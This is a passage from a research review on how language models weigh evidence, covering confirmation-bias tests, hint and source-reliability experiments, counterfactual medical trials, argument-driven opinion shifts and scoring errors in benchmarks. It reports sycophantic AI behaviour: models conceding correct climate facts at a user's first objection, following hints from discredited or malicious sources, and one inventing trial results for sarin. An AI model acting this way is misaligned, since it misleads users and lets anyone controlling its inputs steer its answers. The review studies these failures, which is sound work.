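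These results seem to conflict with the biology test by Igoe and colleagues, in which models revised their probabilities in the right direction on average, but by too much. The answer format may explain some of the difference. Igoe and colleagues asked for probabilities, whereas the zibber and hacking tests asked for a single answer, which hides small revisions. This explanation is more plausible for the hacking cases, where each item may be weak evidence, than for the zibber test, where one fact removes the only stated reason for the conclusion.

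### Failure to look for counter-evidence

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guesses "even numbers that go up by two" and proposes 8, 10, 12 gets a yes but learns little, because that set fits both the guess and the true rule. Proposing 1, 2, 3, which the guess rules out, also gets a yes and shows that the guess is wrong. Only six of the 29 people got the rule right on their first attempt.

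*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a test for language models. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, guesses the rule, proposes three more numbers and learns whether they fit. It can repeat this for up to 45 turns. Every starting set fits at least four plausible rules, such as "all odd" and "the middle number is the largest", so the model can't identify the rule without testing. Each model played 80 games.

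As Wason did, they measured bias by comparing two kinds of test:

test ratio = tests that contradict the current guess ÷ tests that fit it

A low ratio means that the player mostly proposes numbers that fit the player's guess at the rule. Without special instructions, every model had a ratio below 1, from 0.14 to 0.72. The models found the rule in anywhere from 6% of games (Qwen3-8B) to 73% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Jhaveri and colleagues count eleven models, but only eight are distinct, because they count three Qwen3 models twice, once with reasoning mode and once without.

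Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. One tells the player to pick a property of the last set of numbers and propose a set with the opposite property. The other asks the player to find two rules, one for the sets that fit and one for the sets that do not. They report that such prompts raised the average discovery rate from 42% to 56%, but in their detailed results those averages cover only the six runs in reasoning mode. In the five other runs, the average rose from 19% to 25% with the prompt about opposites but fell to 13% with the prompt about two rules.

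Better prompts therefore helped some models find more rules, but it is less clear that they worked by making the models look for counter-evidence. With the prompt about opposites, QwQ-32B's discovery rate rose from 50% to 59% while its test ratio stayed almost the same, at 0.36 and 0.37. Reasoning mode raised Qwen3-32B's discovery rate from 33% to 41% even though its test ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Across models, higher test ratios tended to go with higher discovery rates, but something else clearly affects discovery too.

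A low ratio is not always a mistake, either. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge an objection that the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha made in 1987. If the true rule is narrower than the guess, numbers that fit the guess can prove it wrong. Suppose the guess is "increasing numbers" and the rule is "increasing even numbers". The numbers 1, 2, 3 fit the guess but break the rule, so testing them refutes the guess. The hidden rules in this game are mostly broad, so proposing only numbers that fit the guess is a poor strategy here, but it might work well in a game with narrower rules.

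### Intuition against the facts

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tests whether models get policy questions wrong when the research findings are surprising. It uses 40 published findings from economics and social science, classed as obvious, ambiguous or counter-intuitive. In one well-known counter-intuitive case, Israeli daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late, and lateness increased. Four models answered each question ten times under each of five prompts, for 8,000 answers in all. They were right only 39% of the time about the daycare fines and 38% of the time about whether laws allowing people to carry concealed handguns had increased violent crime.

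Telling the models to reason step by step helped less when the finding was counter-intuitive. On questions about the direction of an effect, it raised accuracy by 26.7 points for obvious findings and 13.8 points for counter-intuitive ones. He concludes that the models' reasoning only partly overcomes their first intuition.

The overall scores give this conclusion little support. Accuracy on the same kind of question, averaged over all five prompts, was 68.2% for obvious findings, 69.0% for counter-intuitive ones and 72.9% for ambiguous ones. If intuition were the main cause of error, accuracy should have been much higher on the obvious findings. The wording may have caused some of the errors. Each question asks what would have happened *without* the policy, so the correct answer for the daycare fines is that lateness would have decreased. A model that recalled the finding correctly but gave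 the effect of introducing the fines would get the direction backwards. It is also uncertain whether the cases were sorted correctly, because three people who predicted the findings to help check the sorting showed only fair agreement.

More importantly, the prompts do not state the findings, so the test sets a model's intuition against what it can recall from training, not against evidence it has been given. One of the five prompts added the claim that some analysts thought the policy had made no difference, but gave no data to support it. This claim cut accuracy on the questions about direction from 72% with the plain prompt to 34.2%. Models that held firmly to their intuitions should not have been so easy to sway.

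A closer example of intuition overriding evidence comes from videos described in Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*. The YouTuber FatherPhi asked chatbots what would happen if he held a pen horizontally in both hands and let go of one end. They predicted that the free end would drop. He then let go on live video and easily held the pen level with one hand, but ChatGPT replied that it had seen the pen rotate as expected. This example shows that the failure can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. In controlled tests of logic, models are less accurate when the premises are unbelievable, although that may partly reflect how they read the task.

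### Agents that run their own experiments

The videos introduce *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), a report on a much larger study. The study examined more than 25,000 runs of AI agents, which are language models connected to tools. The tasks covered eight areas, including identifying unknown ions in a solution, working out molecular structures from spectra, planning chemical syntheses, inferring the layout of an electrical circuit and training machine-learning models. Some tools simulated an experiment, while others controlled real equipment, including an atomic force microscope. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or gpt-oss-120b.

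To study how the agents reasoned, the researchers sampled written records in which an agent explained its steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement, update or commitment, then marked how the steps were connected. On 25 records that people also labelled, its annotations matched theirs 95.7% of the time.

| Pattern | Share of records |
|---|---|
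| Agent obtained a result and went on without using it | 68% |
| Agent stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
| Agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| Agent revised a belief after evidence refuted it | 26% |
| Several independent tests bore on one hypothesis | 7% |

These figures are shares of all the records, some of which may have contained no contradictory evidence. An agent whose first hypothesis was right also had nothing to revise. Science News's report that the agents successfully used contradictory evidence only 26% of the time is therefore easy to misread. A better measure would be how often agents revised a belief when the evidence contradicted it.

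The 68% is also hard to interpret. According to Science News, a task counted if the agent ignored evidence even once, however long the record. The rate was highest, at 82%, in areas where agents mainly carried out a known procedure, but they did well on the simpler versions of those tasks, so many of the unused results may have been harmless. The 60% rate in areas that required agents to form and test hypotheses is more worrying. In those areas, even the best agent scored below 60% on the hardest versions of two tasks, identifying ions and working out molecular structures.

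Commenting on the study in Science News, Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues more broadly that systems built on language models cannot think through events the way people do. He also argues that training one to answer the pen question correctly would not fix its general failure to take in new data.

The study supports part of this claim. The problem seems to lie more in the models than in the software around them. The model's measured reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, while the choice of software connecting it to its tools accounted for 1.5%. Ríos-García and colleagues also gave agents the opening steps of earlier successful runs. One or two steps helped with routine procedures, but on the harder tasks agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

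But the agents did revise a belief after a refutation in about a quarter of the records, so they can use new evidence at least some of the time. The researchers tested only three models, and they compared the agents with an ideal of scientific method, not with people doing the same tasks. People often fall short of that ideal too, as most of Wason's volunteers did. Ríos-García and colleagues think training models on how they reason, and not just on their final answers, could help.

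Some evidence suggests that such training works. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on tests it had proposed in the number game under the prompt about opposites. The model then found more rules without that prompt and improved at a different game, in which the player works out which objects switch on a machine. When it could retry competition mathematics problems after learning that its answer was wrong, it solved 60% of them, compared with 33% without the training. The gains for the larger Qwen3-32B on these problems were too small to be statistically significant. Because the training covered only number rules, the improvement on other tasks suggests that developers do not have to fix the problem one question at a time.

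Instructions can also make a difference. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that planned its own work moved from hypotheses to tests to evidence but never explicitly stated a belief and updated it. It did both when a protocol required it to record a belief and link each change to a particular piece of evidence. The two set-ups that Ríos-García and colleagues compared differed mainly in how the model called its tools, which may be why the choice between them mattered so little. Readers can check a written update against the evidence it cites, but the update does not prove that the evidence changed the agent's belief.

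Newer models still have trouble improving on their first efforts. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and in research tasks the models tended to rely on their first attempts and reuse existing ideas. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reports little sign of learning when models played the same complex board game repeatedly. Both findings fit the view that models hold to what they already have, but neither isolates the cause. A model may keep its first draft because it discounts evidence of a flaw, never checks for one, or stops work as soon as it has an answer to submit.

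## The case that models accept whatever they are told

In He's test of policy questions, the models' accuracy fell by more than half when they were told, without any data, that some analysts thought a policy had made no difference. This result fits a third view, that much of what looks like reasoning from evidence is compliance. On this view, models shift towards whatever answer the prompt suggests, and good evidence moves them for the same reason that a groundless remark does.

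Earlier research treated the problem as a conflict between the text in the prompt and the model's memory. *ClashEval* (2024), by Wu, Wu and Zou, measured how often retrieved text overrode a model's own answer. Such a test shows whether the model followed the text or its memory, but not whether the text deserved to be followed.

### Good and bad evidence on the same side

As the otter example showed, a tester can detect compliance by comparing evidence of different quality that points the same way. There the survey that found cub prints warranted an answer of 0.72, and the radio caller's report only 0.34. Two more prompts could suggest that the otters breed on the river:

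- The prompt asserts that the otters certainly breed there and gives no reason. The answer should stay close to 0.30.
- A walker says that they breed there, but the prompt adds that he is wrong about such things three times out of four. The warranted answer is about 0.13.

The last figure is below the baseline because the walker is three times as likely to say this when it is false as when it is true. His statement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/3 and should lower the odds from 3/7 to 1/7. A fully compliant model would answer 0.72 all four times. SWAY uses confident phrases to test bare assertion, and more recent work has tested unreliable sources.

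### A professor, a friend and a dog

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave four-option exam questions to three small models in reasoning mode (Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B) and added a hint such as "My dog thinks the answer is (C)". Other hints came from a professor or a friend. The researchers chose the hinted option without regard to whether it was correct. They sampled each model's answer 200 to 500 times per question, with and without the hint, to estimate how much the hint changed the probability of that option.

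The dog's hint raised the log-odds (natural log) of the hinted option by an average of 2.40 for Qwen and 2.08 for Gemma. A shift of 2.40 multiplies the odds by 11, so an option that Qwen had chosen 30% of the time would rise to about 83%. In one reasoning trace, Qwen wrote "I must trust the Dog's intuition." The friend's hint had nearly the same effect as the dog's. The professor's hint had a larger effect, 3.86 for Qwen and 3.42 for Gemma.

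For each source, the average shift stayed roughly constant across options that the model had chosen between 10% and 90% of the time without a hint. A perfect reasoner who trusted the source to a fixed degree would show the same pattern, so the fault is in the size of the shift. A shift of 2.40 would be right for an adviser who picks the correct option 79% of the time and otherwise picks at random among the wrong ones. Gemma's shift for the dog would be right for such an adviser who is correct 73% of the time.

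The shift also varied considerably between questions, and much of this variation was the same for every source. When the dog's hint moved a model a long way on a question, the friend's hint usually did too, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89. How far a model moved therefore depended partly on the question and the suggested option, regardless of who suggested it.

In a further experiment, Guo and colleagues removed any doubt about how reliable the source was. The prompt said that an independent predictor was correct with a stated probability, *r*, and otherwise chose at random among the three wrong options. It then gave the predictor's choice, say D. If D is correct, the predictor names it with probability *r*. If another option is correct, it names D with probability (1 − *r*) ÷ 3. The logarithm of the ratio between these gives the shift that Bayes' rule requires:

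warranted shift = ln [3*r* ÷ (1 − *r*)]

A predictor with 25% accuracy is guessing, so its choice should change nothing. The table compares the warranted shift with the average shifts of the two models tested.

| Stated accuracy | Warranted shift | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
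| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |
| 100% | ∞ | 4.41 | 2.10 |

Qwen's shift was almost exactly right for the 95% predictor, but not for the predictors in the rows above it, so a tester who used only the 95% predictor would have wrongly concluded that Qwen weighs evidence well. A predictor that is never correct rules out the option it names, yet Qwen chose that option 79% of the time, up from 49% without the hint. Between 5% and 95% accuracy, the warranted shift rises by 5.89, but Qwen's rose by 1.46, about a quarter as much, and Gemma's by 0.40, about a fourteenth. Gemma also trusted the best predictors far too little, so the same model can look gullible or stubborn depending on which predictor the tester uses.

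Small models may handle percentages badly, but they also gave too much weight to sources the prompt discredited in plain words. When the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the average shift in both models fell to 0.44, much less than for the dog. But a hint from someone who wants the model to fail should count against the option it names. In another version, the hint appeared in a passage supposedly retrieved from a question-and-answer website. Warning the model that the passage was untrusted and not to rely on its answer reduced the shift by 1.0 to 2.0, but a shift of 1.0 to 2.1 remained.

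The models did respond to what the hints said. When a hint said the professor thought the answer was *not* C, the log-odds of C fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. The models had much more trouble discounting a claim because of its source than understanding the claim.

Guo and colleagues suggest that training could cause this. They built a very small model that received hints from two sources, one correct about 47.5% of the time on four-option questions and the other no better than chance. At first the model learned to respond to each source appropriately. They then rewarded it for choosing the hinted answer whichever source gave it, and it began to follow the useless source as well. Such a reward is therefore enough to produce the pattern, but the experiment doesn't show that the developers of Qwen or Gemma used one. The researchers also picked the stage of training to analyse because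 its results looked like those of the real models.

The study's main limit is its small models, which have between two and four billion parameters. The researchers needed hundreds of answers to every question, and larger models would have cost too much. *What Counts as Evidence?* found that larger models can make some use of a source's record when the prompt restates it at the point of judgement.

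### Clinical trials of ladders and mustard gas

The dog's opinion is bad evidence because of its source. A claim can also be so implausible that even good evidence should leave some doubt. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would show that doubt. Its dataset, MedCounterFact, starts from 203 questions about the conclusions of Cochrane reviews, which are expert summaries of medical research. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another, and comes with an average of about two randomised trials that settle it.

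The researchers replaced the treatment named in both the question and the trials with a nonsense word such as "blirbex", a real treatment for some other condition, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a dangerous substance such as mustard gas. They changed nothing else in the trials. They gave the resulting 809 items to nine models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B. The models could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain".

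The main measure is the evidence adherence rate, the share of answers that match the experts' original conclusion about the real treatment, which Mo and colleagues report as a spread across models. When the prompt included the trials, the rate barely changed after the substitution, whichever kind of term replaced the treatment. In one example, the altered trials used the word "ladder" for a way of starting people on HIV treatment quickly, and Llama 3.1 8B answered that offering a ladder increased the share of people who started treatment. Without the trials, the models answered "uncertain" more often and matched the original conclusion less often, so they had some ability to recognise a strange treatment.

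A sceptical prompt instructed the models to question whether the claims were plausible and to lean towards "uncertain" if they were not. It made all the models more cautious about both real and fake treatments. Under this prompt, replacing the real treatment with a fake one raised the rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average in every model. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and neither did a model trained on medical text. Telling the models they were experienced clinicians made no difference.

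The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned the problem either. With the trials in the prompt, up to 80% of the responses about dangerous substances gave no sign that anything was wrong. Some responses explained the oddity away, including one that suggested "SIM card" might mean a flat, absorbable material. Explicit objections were rare, though one response said that cocaine would not be part of an HIV regimen and questioned the article's reliability. Having a second model flag implausible or dangerous evidence in advance made two small models slightly more cautious, but they still mostly followed the trials.

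Not all of these results show compliance. New drugs often have names that look like nonsense, so a model that reads two sound trials of "blirbex" and reports their result has done what it should. The substitution changed only how believable the treatment was, not the quality of the trials. Also, 46% of the original conclusions were "no difference", which is what you would expect anyway if a trial compared a bowling ball with no treatment. Adherence on such an item doesn't show that the model suspended its judgement.

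The tests with dangerous substances are stronger evidence for this view, especially under the sceptical prompt, because the models had the relevant knowledge and were instructed to use it. Even here, trust in the evidence does not fully explain the results. When asked about the nerve agent sarin with no trials in the prompt, GPT-5-mini described improvements in a sarin group and concluded that sarin worked as well as other support for patients. The question assumed that someone had made this comparison, and the model invented results to match.

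### Arguments on contested questions

Contested questions have no established answer, so it is easier to measure how readily a model changes its position than to judge whether it should. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, took 107 issues from Encyclopedia Britannica's ProCon website, which collects arguments on public debates in the United States. They asked models for a position with no arguments, with arguments on one side only, with three arguments on one side and one on the other, and with equal numbers on each side. They worded the questions neutrally and varied the order of the arguments.

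All nine models shifted towards the side the arguments supported on many issues. Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly on whether to take down historic statues. It favoured removal every time when given only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time when given only arguments against it. When given three arguments against removal and one in favour, it opposed removal 59.4% of the time.

Each issue also gets a score for "open-mindedness" between 0 and 100:

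score = 100 × sum of (weight × change in the share of "pro" answers) ÷ 9

The sum covers only the cases in which the model's most common answer flipped. The weight is 1 for one-sided arguments, 2 for three arguments against one and 3 for balanced arguments, so a flip counts most when the arguments give the least reason for it. A model that began entirely on one side, switched whenever the arguments favoured the other and kept its answer when they were balanced would score only 33. The actual averages were lower, from 5.2 to 7.1 on the full set of issues, which suggests that on many issues the arguments did not change the model's usual answer. In 38.6% of the combinations of model and issue, the model gave the same answer at least 95% of the time before it saw any arguments.

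One result is hard to explain by simple compliance. Given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, Llama 3.1 405B opposed the law every time. When one argument in favour was added, it opposed the law only 6.7% of the time. A model that accepted whatever most of the text supported would have continued to oppose the law. The added argument may have been very good, or it may have let the model return to a position it already favoured.

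*Echoes of Agreement* (Kaur, 2025) ran a similar test on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, an online quiz about political views. GPT-4 wrote one argument for each statement and one against it, and four other models rated their agreement with the statements from −2 to 2. The table gives the average ratings when an argument appeared in the same prompt as the statement.

| Model | No argument | Supporting argument | Opposing argument |
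|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | −0.38 | 0.39 | −1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.39 | 0.35 | −0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 | −0.31 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Mistral | −0.28 | 0.79 | −0.58 |

Every model agreed more after a supporting argument than after an opposing one. But Llama also agreed more after an opposing argument than after no argument, and DeepSeek's agreement did not rise after a supporting one. Without the baseline column, a tester would have missed both results. When Llama gave its opinion first and received the opposing argument in a second message, its average agreement fell from −0.29 to −0.62, so the increase in the original test may be due to the format of the prompt.

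Kaur interprets these shifts as a degree of sycophancy. The shifts alone can't establish this, since an open-minded person would also move after hearing a good argument. The study offers more direct evidence from about 30,000 arguments that people had rated for quality. Kaur reports that an argument's strength influenced how often the models moved in its direction, which wouldn't happen if they were simply complying. The models' opinions on some statements were also hard to shift, including one that governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public, while their opinions about charity and social security changed readily.

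### Disagreement with no evidence behind it

A user who says only that an answer is wrong has given no new evidence except their disagreement. In November 2026, University College London and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, published *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report that tested how models respond in this situation. Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) explains that the experiment obtained correct factual answers from fifteen models and then challenged those answers repeatedly. Every model eventually accepted some false statements.

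Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, and that about eight in ten of the concessions came at the first sign of disagreement. The timing matters more for the compliance view than the total does, because a first objection usually contains little beyond the disagreement itself. A model that gave way only after a long exchange might have been responding to something the user said along the way.

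The models kept some of their correct answers. Euronews' *Can you trust AI on climate?* (2026) puts their accuracy on climate questions in English at about 90%. A fall of 35 points from near that level would still leave them right more than half the time. The experiment also started only from correct answers, so any change of answer counted as an error. If the models abandon wrong answers just as quickly, they may treat an objection as a request to try again. That habit would be reasonable if users mostly objected to real mistakes, but it is a poor one when the model has correctly stated an established fact.

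These concessions contrast with the test about hacking groups, where models usually kept their first answer as new evidence arrived, even though that answer was often wrong. The two experiments used different tasks, so they don't prove that objections change models' answers more than evidence does. A direct test would respond to the same wrong answer with a relevant fact in one conversation and with only disagreement in another.

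Invented evidence is a separate case because it gives the model something to weigh. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) tested this by supplying fabricated evidence for realistic misinformation. GPT-5 judged 96.0% of the false claims correctly without the fabricated evidence, but its accuracy fell to 63.6% in the first round of the attack and 58.8% in the second. If the model can't check a source, some shift toward the claim is reasonable, since the same text would be good evidence if it were genuine. How much is reasonable depends on how sure the model was to begin with and how likely it is that someone would make such evidence up.

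Models may also be worse at judging evidence than at recalling facts. InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026) reports that the best systems in the UNESCO tests answered 88–96% of basic factual questions correctly but scored only 71–77% when deciding whether particular evidence supported a scientific claim. A model that can't tell whether evidence supports a claim has little basis for disagreeing with a user who insists that it does.

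### When it is right to follow the prompt

People often give a model documents because they want an answer based on them. A company may want to know what its policy requires, and a researcher may want a summary of trials too recent for the model to have seen in training. A model that rejected documents whenever they conflicted with its training would be useless for both. Mo and colleagues accept that models should generally follow the material they receive, but say it is unclear when safety should take priority over faithfulness to the prompt. Their ordinary prompt asked for an answer based on the article summaries, so a model that reported the summaries' claims about ladders had followed its instructions, though it should also have mentioned that a ladder is a strange thing to find in a trial of HIV treatment.

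Being persuaded by an argument is not a fault either. Triedman and Shmatikov named their benchmark after John Stuart Mill, who argued that a free society depends on listening to opposing views. They don't judge how open-minded a model should be, but they warn that if authoritative text easily changes a model's position, anyone who controls a trusted source, or can push their own text to the top of the search results, can influence what the model tells its users.

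This defence works better for the professor's hint than for the dog's, because a professor's opinion is real evidence about an exam question. It doesn't work for the predictor that is never correct, or for the passage with a warning attached, where the user told the models to ignore the suggested answer and they still moved towards it. The way a prompt presents a claim can also signal whether the user wants the model to accept it, so some apparent compliance is a response to the request.

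Models also don't always accept what they are told in the tests that come closest to varying the quality of the evidence. The models in the biology test by Igoe and colleagues barely changed their judgments after inconclusive results, and those in the hint study gave more weight to a professor than to a dog. To measure how much of a model's change in judgment is compliance, a tester could give it two trials of the same believable treatment with the same reported result, one large and well controlled and the other tiny and badly run. MedCounterFact instead kept the trials the same and changed the treatment.

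## The case that many recorded failures are scoring errors

After a model answers, a program, a person or a second model scores the reply. A fourth view of these tests is that some reported failures to use evidence arise at this stage. A scoring failure occurs when the scoring procedure marks a sound response wrong. The fault may lie in the parser (the program that finds the answer in the reply), the answer key, or the judge (usually another language model) that grades the reply. If a model consistently favours one answer label, such as "unknown", recording only the top-rated label can also hide the effect of evidence.

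Scoring errors that are equally common in every condition lower all the scores, but errors that are more common in one condition create a difference between conditions, which is what these tests are designed to detect. A crossed design doesn't prevent this, because changing the prompt can change the form of a reply as well as its content.

### The parser

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* contains a clear example. In a small synthetic test, the model Qwen3-4B used records in the prompt to answer 100 questions. Each question had two versions of its record, and the model answered each version twice with a wrong hint and twice without, for a total of 800 replies. The parser marked 154 of 400 replies correct without the hint and 0 of 400 with it. These scores made it look as if the hint had completely overridden the evidence.

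The researchers then read the replies and found that every reply scored as wrong gave the correct answer, followed by a short marker naming the source. The prompt included an instruction to add this marker, but the parser treated it as part of the answer, so the answer didn't match the key. When the researchers deleted the markers and ran the same parser again, all 800 replies were scored as correct.

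The error looked like an effect of the hint because the model cited its source more often when it was given the hint. It added the citation marker to all 400 replies with the hint, but to only 246 of the 400 without it. The parser was in effect counting these markers, so the apparent 38.5-point drop in accuracy was a difference in formatting. More questions or better-matched prompts would only have made the false result look more certain.

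This was one small model on artificial questions, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. A broader study, *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026), compared pattern-matching scorers with a language model's judgements of the same answers from 36 models on 15 tasks. People who checked a sample agreed with those judgements 97.5% of the time. On questions whose answers had to come from a supplied passage, the pattern-matching scorer understated accuracy by 12 to 31 points for the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models whose scores the paper lists.

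Better parsing alone would not have recovered most of the lost points. Gemma-3 4B lost 30.8 points even though the parser found its answers almost every time. The loss came from comparing those answers with the reference, often because the model had added extra words to a correct answer. But for the smallest Llama model, replies the parser could not read accounted for 18.1 of the 23.9 points lost.

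Length limits can also cut off answers. In *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), a cap on reply length stopped two reasoning models before they stated a choice, making about 95% of their responses unusable. Letting the models finish and then asking for the choice in a fixed format made 96–100% of responses usable for every affected model. With the cap in place, comparisons between models would have depended partly on how briefly they reasoned.

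Scoring errors can also raise a model's score. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026), an audit of benchmarks that combine text and images, found that one official scorer added 22 points to one model's result and took 19 from another's. On 153 of 600 items in one benchmark, the scorer read a Llama model's answer correctly and then replaced it.

Some parsers are more reliable. *LogicSkills* (2026) sampled 100 replies, both correct and incorrect, and had GPT-4o compare each one with the answer the parser had extracted from it. GPT-4o flagged five. A person reviewed those five and ten of the others, and found one clear error and one ambiguous case. The same check would suit an evidence test if the sample covered every condition.

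A second scorer with different weaknesses also helps identify scoring errors. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) compares a judge with an exact-match scorer and traces their disagreements to different standards of correctness, cut-off replies and unreadable formats. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports both a strict and a lenient score. Reporting both keeps formatting errors visible, and these are real faults because software that expects a fixed format can't use a correct answer it can't read.

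### The answer key

Even when a parser reads a reply correctly, the score may be wrong because the answer key is wrong. In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) asked 28 models 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, first without the relevant clause and then with it. Epstein called a case a reasoning failure if the model was wrong both times. An early version of the results, from 25 models, had 168 such failures in 3,042 pairs of answers.

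Many of these answers were right but worded differently from the answer key. For example, the scorer rejected "the entire limb" because the key had "entire_limb". Epstein added a fixed list of options to nine of the affected questions and re-ran every model on them. Recorded reasoning failures on those nine questions fell from 107 to 16. The other 61 failures were on questions Epstein did not re-run, so the total fell from 168 to 77.

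Part of this fall may occur because recognising an answer in a list is easier than producing it, and the data can't separate this effect from the effect of wording. Ignoring differences in capitals, dashes, underscores and articles turned 25 of the 107 failures into correct answers, so at least that many failed only because of their form. Most of the rest involved paraphrase, and a person would have to read the original answers to decide how many were right.

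Answer keys can also be out of date. One question asked how long an Aboriginal teenager should receive preventive treatment after a single episode of acute rheumatic fever without heart disease. The key gave ten years or until age 21, based on a 2017 review, but the national guideline had changed the minimum to five years in 2020. Nineteen of the 28 models were marked wrong for giving the current answer, and eight were marked right for giving the old one. The clause supplied with the question was also out of date, so a model that followed it would have matched the wrong key. Epstein therefore withdrew the results from the condition that included the clause.

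A translated question may no longer match its answer key. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, traced one group of errors to a word problem about dogs whose puppies have spots. The Bengali and Chinese translations left out the statement that one owner's 702 puppies were spotted. The correct answer to the English problem is 801 out of 900, or 89%, but the translated text supports 99 out of 900, or 11%. All twelve models scored zero on these items in both languages, although many reasoned correctly from the text they were given.

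The best check is for a second person to work out the answer from exactly the text the model received. It is sensible to start with questions that nearly every model fails, but agreement among models can't settle whether a key is right. Most of Epstein's models were right about rheumatic fever when the key was wrong, yet on a billing question eight of nine models gave the same answer, which contradicted the official source. Automatic checks also miss errors. Beesetty compared the numbers in different translations and found a quantity missing from another problem, but this didn't reveal the spots missing from the puppy problem, because all of that problem's numbers were still there.

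### A pull towards one label

Some tests calculate the probability a model assigns to each permitted label, such as "true", "false" or "unknown", and record the most probable label as its answer, rather than asking the model to write one. If the model assigns too much probability to "unknown" on every question, the recorded answer may never change, even though the evidence changes the probabilities.

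*Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (Yan, Wang and Pan, 2026) tested for scoring errors with logic problems that state facts and rules and ask whether a conclusion follows. On one set, Qwen3.5-9B rated the label "unknown" highest for 999 of 1,000 problems. A third of the problems had that answer, so its accuracy was one in three, the same as guessing.

Their correction adds a constant to each label's score:

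corrected score = original score + offset for that label

The offsets are the same for every problem. Yan and colleagues chose them on a separate set of problems, without looking at the correct answers, so that the model would give each label about as often as they assumed it should occur. Here that meant a third of the time each. One problem whose correct answer was "true" shows the effect:

| | True | False | Unknown |
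|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | −5.89 | −6.18 | −3.49 |
| Offset | +3.25 | +1.55 | 0 |
| Corrected score | −2.64 | −4.63 | −3.49 |

The scores are logarithms of probabilities, so the model's answer is the option with the score closest to zero. The correction changes the answer from "unknown" to "true". Accuracy on the whole set rose from 33.3% to 60.2%, and offsets chosen from only 25 problems gave 58.0% on average.

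Evening out the labels would not raise accuracy by itself, because corrected answers unrelated to the individual problems would still be right only a third of the time. Yan and colleagues checked this by shuffling the corrected answers among the problems, which keeps the number of each label the same. They also looked separately at problems that a simple word-counting program got wrong. On those from ProofWriter, a set of logic problems in everyday language, Qwen3.5-9B got 65.1% right after correction, about 30 points above the shuffled answers. The original scores must therefore have contained information about the particular facts and rules in each prompt.

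The method assumes that the tester knows how common each label is. That assumption was correct here because all the test sets were balanced, but results elsewhere could be worse. On the first set, the correction fixed 371 answers but made 102 correct ones wrong. It did not reliably help two models from the older Pythia family. It also doesn't change the answer a user would have received. Like the shifts in first-word scores that Lei and Liu measured, the recovered accuracy shows that the evidence affected the model's scores, even though the recorded answer didn't reflect it.

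A tester can easily check for this problem by counting how often the model gives each label in each condition. If one label dominates, the tester adjusts the label scores by offsets chosen on separate problems. If a model outputs "unknown" after both survey findings in the otter example, the findings may have had no effect on its scores, or they may have shifted the scores too little to overcome its bias toward that label.

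### The judge

Tests that score explanations usually need a judge, and judges are much better at some decisions than others. Beesetty's study began as an attempt to measure how often a model notices a necessary detail in a problem and then drops or misuses it, an error that closely resembles mentioning the evidence and then ignoring it. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 2,316 replies to math word problems in eleven languages, and native speakers of all eleven reviewed 179 of them.

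Beesetty measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The judge and the native speakers agreed closely on whether an answer was correct, with a kappa of 0.932 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance). They agreed much less on whether a wrong answer showed this type of error. Their agreement there was 50.7%, against 45.7% expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.093.

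People could apply the category fairly consistently. When a second native speaker of each language labelled the wrong answers, the two sets of people agreed with a kappa of 0.659, after Beesetty set aside the replies that the second group called unclear. The instructions mattered most. The judge's original instructions were to look for evidence of several types of error, while the people had a narrower definition, an example and one yes-or-no question. When the same model received the people's instructions, its agreement with the second group on the same replies rose from 0.147 to 0.636.

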